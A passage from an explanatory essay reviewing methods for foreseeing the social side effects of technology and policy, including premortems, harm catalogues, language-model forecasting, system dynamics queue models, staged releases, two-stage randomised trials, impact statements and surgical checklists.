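Collins also describes a stronger 2016 test by Gallop and Bischoff. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. Expert judges, who didn't know which method a team had used, rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible.

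The plan came from a real project, so the judges could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at finding serious problems that the original planners had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in three of the comparisons. This is good evidence that premortems help people foresee problems, though it isn't clear that the result carries over from a torpedo to how the public will use an app.

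*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports experiments in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less overconfident, but had the side effect of making them more likely to blame a future failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Premortems did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

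Users' reactions are also partly outside a designer's control, so this shift in attention might help a team notice them. It won't help if the team assumes it can't influence those reactions and leaves the design unchanged.

A little evidence suggests that premortems improve results. In a trial with 52 army cadets, teams that used one during timed field exercises committed fewer fouls than teams that checked their plans the army's usual way, and took no longer. But cadets see within hours whether a plan worked, while a product's side effects may take years to appear.

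### Catalogues of past harms

Some researchers who never look for side effects say they have no method for it, and reading about other people's mistakes is an easy place to start. *Blip* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a searchable catalogue of about 5,700 harmful consequences of digital technology. The team's software finds them in magazines such as *WIRED* and *The Verge*, writes a short summary of each, and sorts them by the part of life they affect, such as health or politics. When the team checked 50 summaries, 42 were accurate. The sorting was much less accurate, at 38%.

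They tested Blip with nine computer scientists who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality. Participants first listed harmful consequences in their field from memory, then searched online for more, and finally used Blip:

| Source | New consequences listed | Minutes spent | New consequences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 7.5 | 0.81 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.2 | 0.47 |
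| Blip | 7.00 | 10.5 | 0.67 |

All nine participants used Blip last, after they had listed the most obvious consequences, which makes its result more impressive. But they could copy consequences from the screen into their lists, so the count partly measures what the catalogue contains. Pang and colleagues recruited people through personal connections and their institution's chat channels, and two of the nine already worked on ethics-related topics.

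Another six researchers used Blip to look for problems with their own projects. All found several relevant consequences, in less than 15 minutes on average, and could act on some immediately. Pang and colleagues didn't test whether the projects then caused less harm.

A catalogue is most useful for problems that recur. It is less useful for responses nobody has seen before, or for those too mundane for journalists to report, such as the hours staff spend changing their passwords.

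### Asking a language model

A language model can list possible harms in seconds and can also assign a probability to each. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a kind of premortem, a prompt that tells a model to assume the consensus forecast was badly wrong, first too high and then too low, and explain the mistake. Another prompt tells it to look for uncertain causes that would change the forecast most. For the bail reform, one of these would surely be whether judges follow the recommendation.

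Researchers can check such forecasts against events more easily than they can check a general list of worries. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 predict how people would respond to each version of a survey, then compared its predictions with 476 measured effects. The correlation was 0.85, and human forecasters did no better. GPT-4's correlation was just as high for unpublished studies that it couldn't have read about in training.

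GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. But survey experiments measure what people say within minutes of reading something, so predicting their results doesn't show that a model can predict that Mexico City's drivers will take taxis, or that a hospital will hold patients in ambulances to meet a target. A model's predictions can also correlate highly with the real effects but get their sizes wrong, and the size of an effect usually determines whether an intervention is worthwhile.

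Famous cases such as that of Kentucky's judges can't show whether a language model can forecast social effects, because the outcomes may be in its training data. A company could instead record forecasts from a model and from its own staff before each launch, then score both against what had happened a year later.

### Simulating a response over time

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester founded, is a way of forecasting how a response builds up. A modeller lists the quantities that accumulate, such as a queue, and what makes each rise or fall. The modeller then adds the feedback between them, puts in numbers and runs the model forward in time.

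Suppose a clinic has 400 people waiting. It receives 100 referrals a week and treats 100 patients, so the wait is four weeks. New scheduling software lets it treat 110. If referrals don't change, the queue shrinks by 10 a week and disappears after 40 weeks. But family doctors may refer more patients once the wait is shorter. Suppose they send five more a week for every week that the wait falls below four:

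| Weeks after launch | People waiting if referrals stay the same | People waiting if referrals respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 300 | 333 |
| 20 | 200 | 291 |
| 40 | 0 | 248 |

The queue eventually settles at 220. At that point the wait is two weeks, so doctors send ten extra patients a week, and these use up all the extra capacity. The response has offset 55% of the expected fall in the queue. (This may not be a bad result, since some of the extra patients presumably needed treatment.)

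If doctors sent 20 more patients for each week instead of five, the queue would settle at 385, hardly lower than before. So the forecast depends heavily on a number the modeller has to estimate, and, as Lucas warned, an estimate made under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Still, a clinic that has built the model knows what to measure in the first few weeks.

A model like this won't help people who misread its graphs, as many did with the bathtub tasks. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, Sterman tested whether an introductory system dynamics course helped MIT graduate students with these problems. They improved a lot, and fewer assumed that a quantity must rise and fall with its inflow, although a minority still did. That is encouraging, but doing better on such problems is only a first step towards forecasting what people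 will do.

Training can also help forecasters acknowledge their uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. A designer who forecasts 5% to 40% more trips, instead of exactly 5%, has a better reason to run a trial, even though the range doesn't give the right answer.

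### Releasing a product in stages

Many companies release a product to a few users, watch what happens, and then expand or withdraw it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps between February and November, starting with the smallest version, because it worried that people would use the model to produce disinformation. By the last step it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody can tell from a single staged release whether the delay gave people time to prepare or there was little to worry about.

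A short first stage can miss responses that develop slowly and exaggerate those that fade, as VPN use in Britain did after an initial surge. A small first stage can miss effects that depend on how many people take part. For example, an app that sends drivers down a quiet street works well if 1% of them use it, but not if half do.

### Trials that vary how many people are treated

An ordinary randomised trial has the same weakness. Suppose a town has 100 people looking for work and 40 vacancies, and counselling makes a job seeker 1.5 times as likely to get a job as somebody without it. Counselling creates no new vacancies:

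| Share of job seekers counselled | Counselled people who find work | Others who find work | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| 50% | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| 75% | 44% | 29% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | – | 40% |

A researcher who counsels half of the town and compares the two halves finds a gain of 16 percentage points. The overall gain for the town is zero, because the counselled people took jobs that the others would have got. To discover this, the researcher needs to compare towns where different shares of people receive counselling, including some where nobody does.

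Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used two-stage randomization to study a French programme for young graduates who had trouble finding stable work. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered intensive counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Within each area, they then randomly chose who would get the offer. Nearly 30,000 people took part.

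J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that, after eight months, job seekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work than others in the same area. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have found it than job seekers in areas with no programme. The offer therefore made people only about 0.4 points more likely to find long-term work than if the programme hadn't come to their area. An ordinary trial, which compares only people in the same area, would have reported a gain about six times as large.

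Where half of the job seekers got the offer, the average effect would be 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 2.1, or a loss of about 0.9 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the averages are uncertain, and Crépon and colleagues conclude only that the programme had very little net benefit. Losses were largest in extremely competitive job markets, where job seekers without the offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work than people in areas without the programme. The gains for people who got the offer had disappeared after 12 months.

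J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, adds that only 35% of those who got the offer enrolled. The rest got no counselling but had to compete with people who did, which partly explains why the offer had so little effect.

This method gives the best evidence of any described here, because it measures what happened to everyone, including people the designer never meant to affect. It is also among the hardest to use, because it requires many separate groups that don't influence each other much. A ride-hailing company can vary a new feature from city to city, but a company with one worldwide social network has no unaffected area to compare against.

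### Statements, reviews and liability

Better forecasts won't change what designers do if they already expect a harm and give it little weight. One remedy is to make them write the harm down. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work on society. Pang and colleagues cite two analyses of these statements. One found that the statements broadened thinking about how research could affect society, but the other found that authors tended to dwell on the benefits. This isn't surprising, since they had finished the research and wanted reviewers to like it.

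The conference has since moved the question into a checklist, whose wording is reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). Authors say whether they discuss positive and negative effects, and those who don't should explain why. The guidelines suggest considering harms from correct use, wrong results and misuse. They add that someone who develops a general method for training neural networks needn't point out that it could help people make deepfakes faster.

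That exemption saves thousands of authors from writing the same paragraph. But when a method makes training cheaper, people may train more models, much as owners of efficient air conditioners run them more. The authors most likely to cause this rebound could easily conclude that they have nothing to report.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires applicants to participating grant programmes to describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel from several disciplines can ask for changes, and the university releases the funds only once the review is complete. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers after the first year, in which the panel worked with a large AI grant programme. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

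A change to the project is better evidence than a longer list of concerns. But with so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and respondents who may need the panel's approval again have a reason to be polite about it. We also don't know whether the changed projects did less harm.

Liability gives designers a more direct reason to care about social effects. The comparison between American and British banks suggests that it can work, at least when victims know they have lost money and can tell whom to blame. It is much less useful when the harm is spread thinly, since people are unlikely to sue over a navigation app making their street a little busier.

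Liability could also discourage people from looking for social effects. If a court can use the notes from a premortem to show that a company knew about a danger, the company's lawyers may prefer that it not hold premortems. The European directive on defective products partly avoids this problem, because a manufacturer can't use its own ignorance as a defence.

### Delay, false alarms and box-ticking

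Looking for side effects can do harm by delaying something useful. Suppose a new safety device has a 90% chance of preventing 100 injuries a year and a 10% chance of causing 100 extra injuries a year. Delaying it for a six-month trial would allow 50 injuries that it would have prevented if it works, or 45 on average. If the device is harmful and nobody would notice for five years, launching it without a trial would cause 500 injuries, or 50 on average, so the trial is just about worthwhile. If people would notice and withdraw the device within a year, it would be better to launch at once and watch carefully.

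Official reviews can take much longer than six months. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects. A 2020 government review found that these statements took four and a half years on average.

False alarms also take time to investigate. If each investigation costs £5,000 and one concern in 20 turns out to be serious, a company spends £100,000 for every serious problem it finds. That is worth spending to find a problem that would have cost £1 million, but not one that would have cost £50,000. A tool that produces more concerns is an improvement only if enough of the extra ones are serious. Pang and colleagues counted any consequence that already existed or was reasonable, so a company can't work out from their results how many of the seven extra concerns would have been worth investigating.

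Staff may also complete a checklist without thinking, like the team that filled in its risk assessment forms afterwards to satisfy clients. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from surgery. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. Ontario then told its hospitals to use one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of those hospitals and found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% of patients, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

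Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent than the eight hospitals in the earlier study, which may have overestimated the benefit because it had no comparison group. But those eight hospitals had chosen to take part and trained their teams, while many in Ontario were following an order. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but those reports couldn't show whether surgeons had stopped to discuss the patient or a nurse had ticked the boxes alone.
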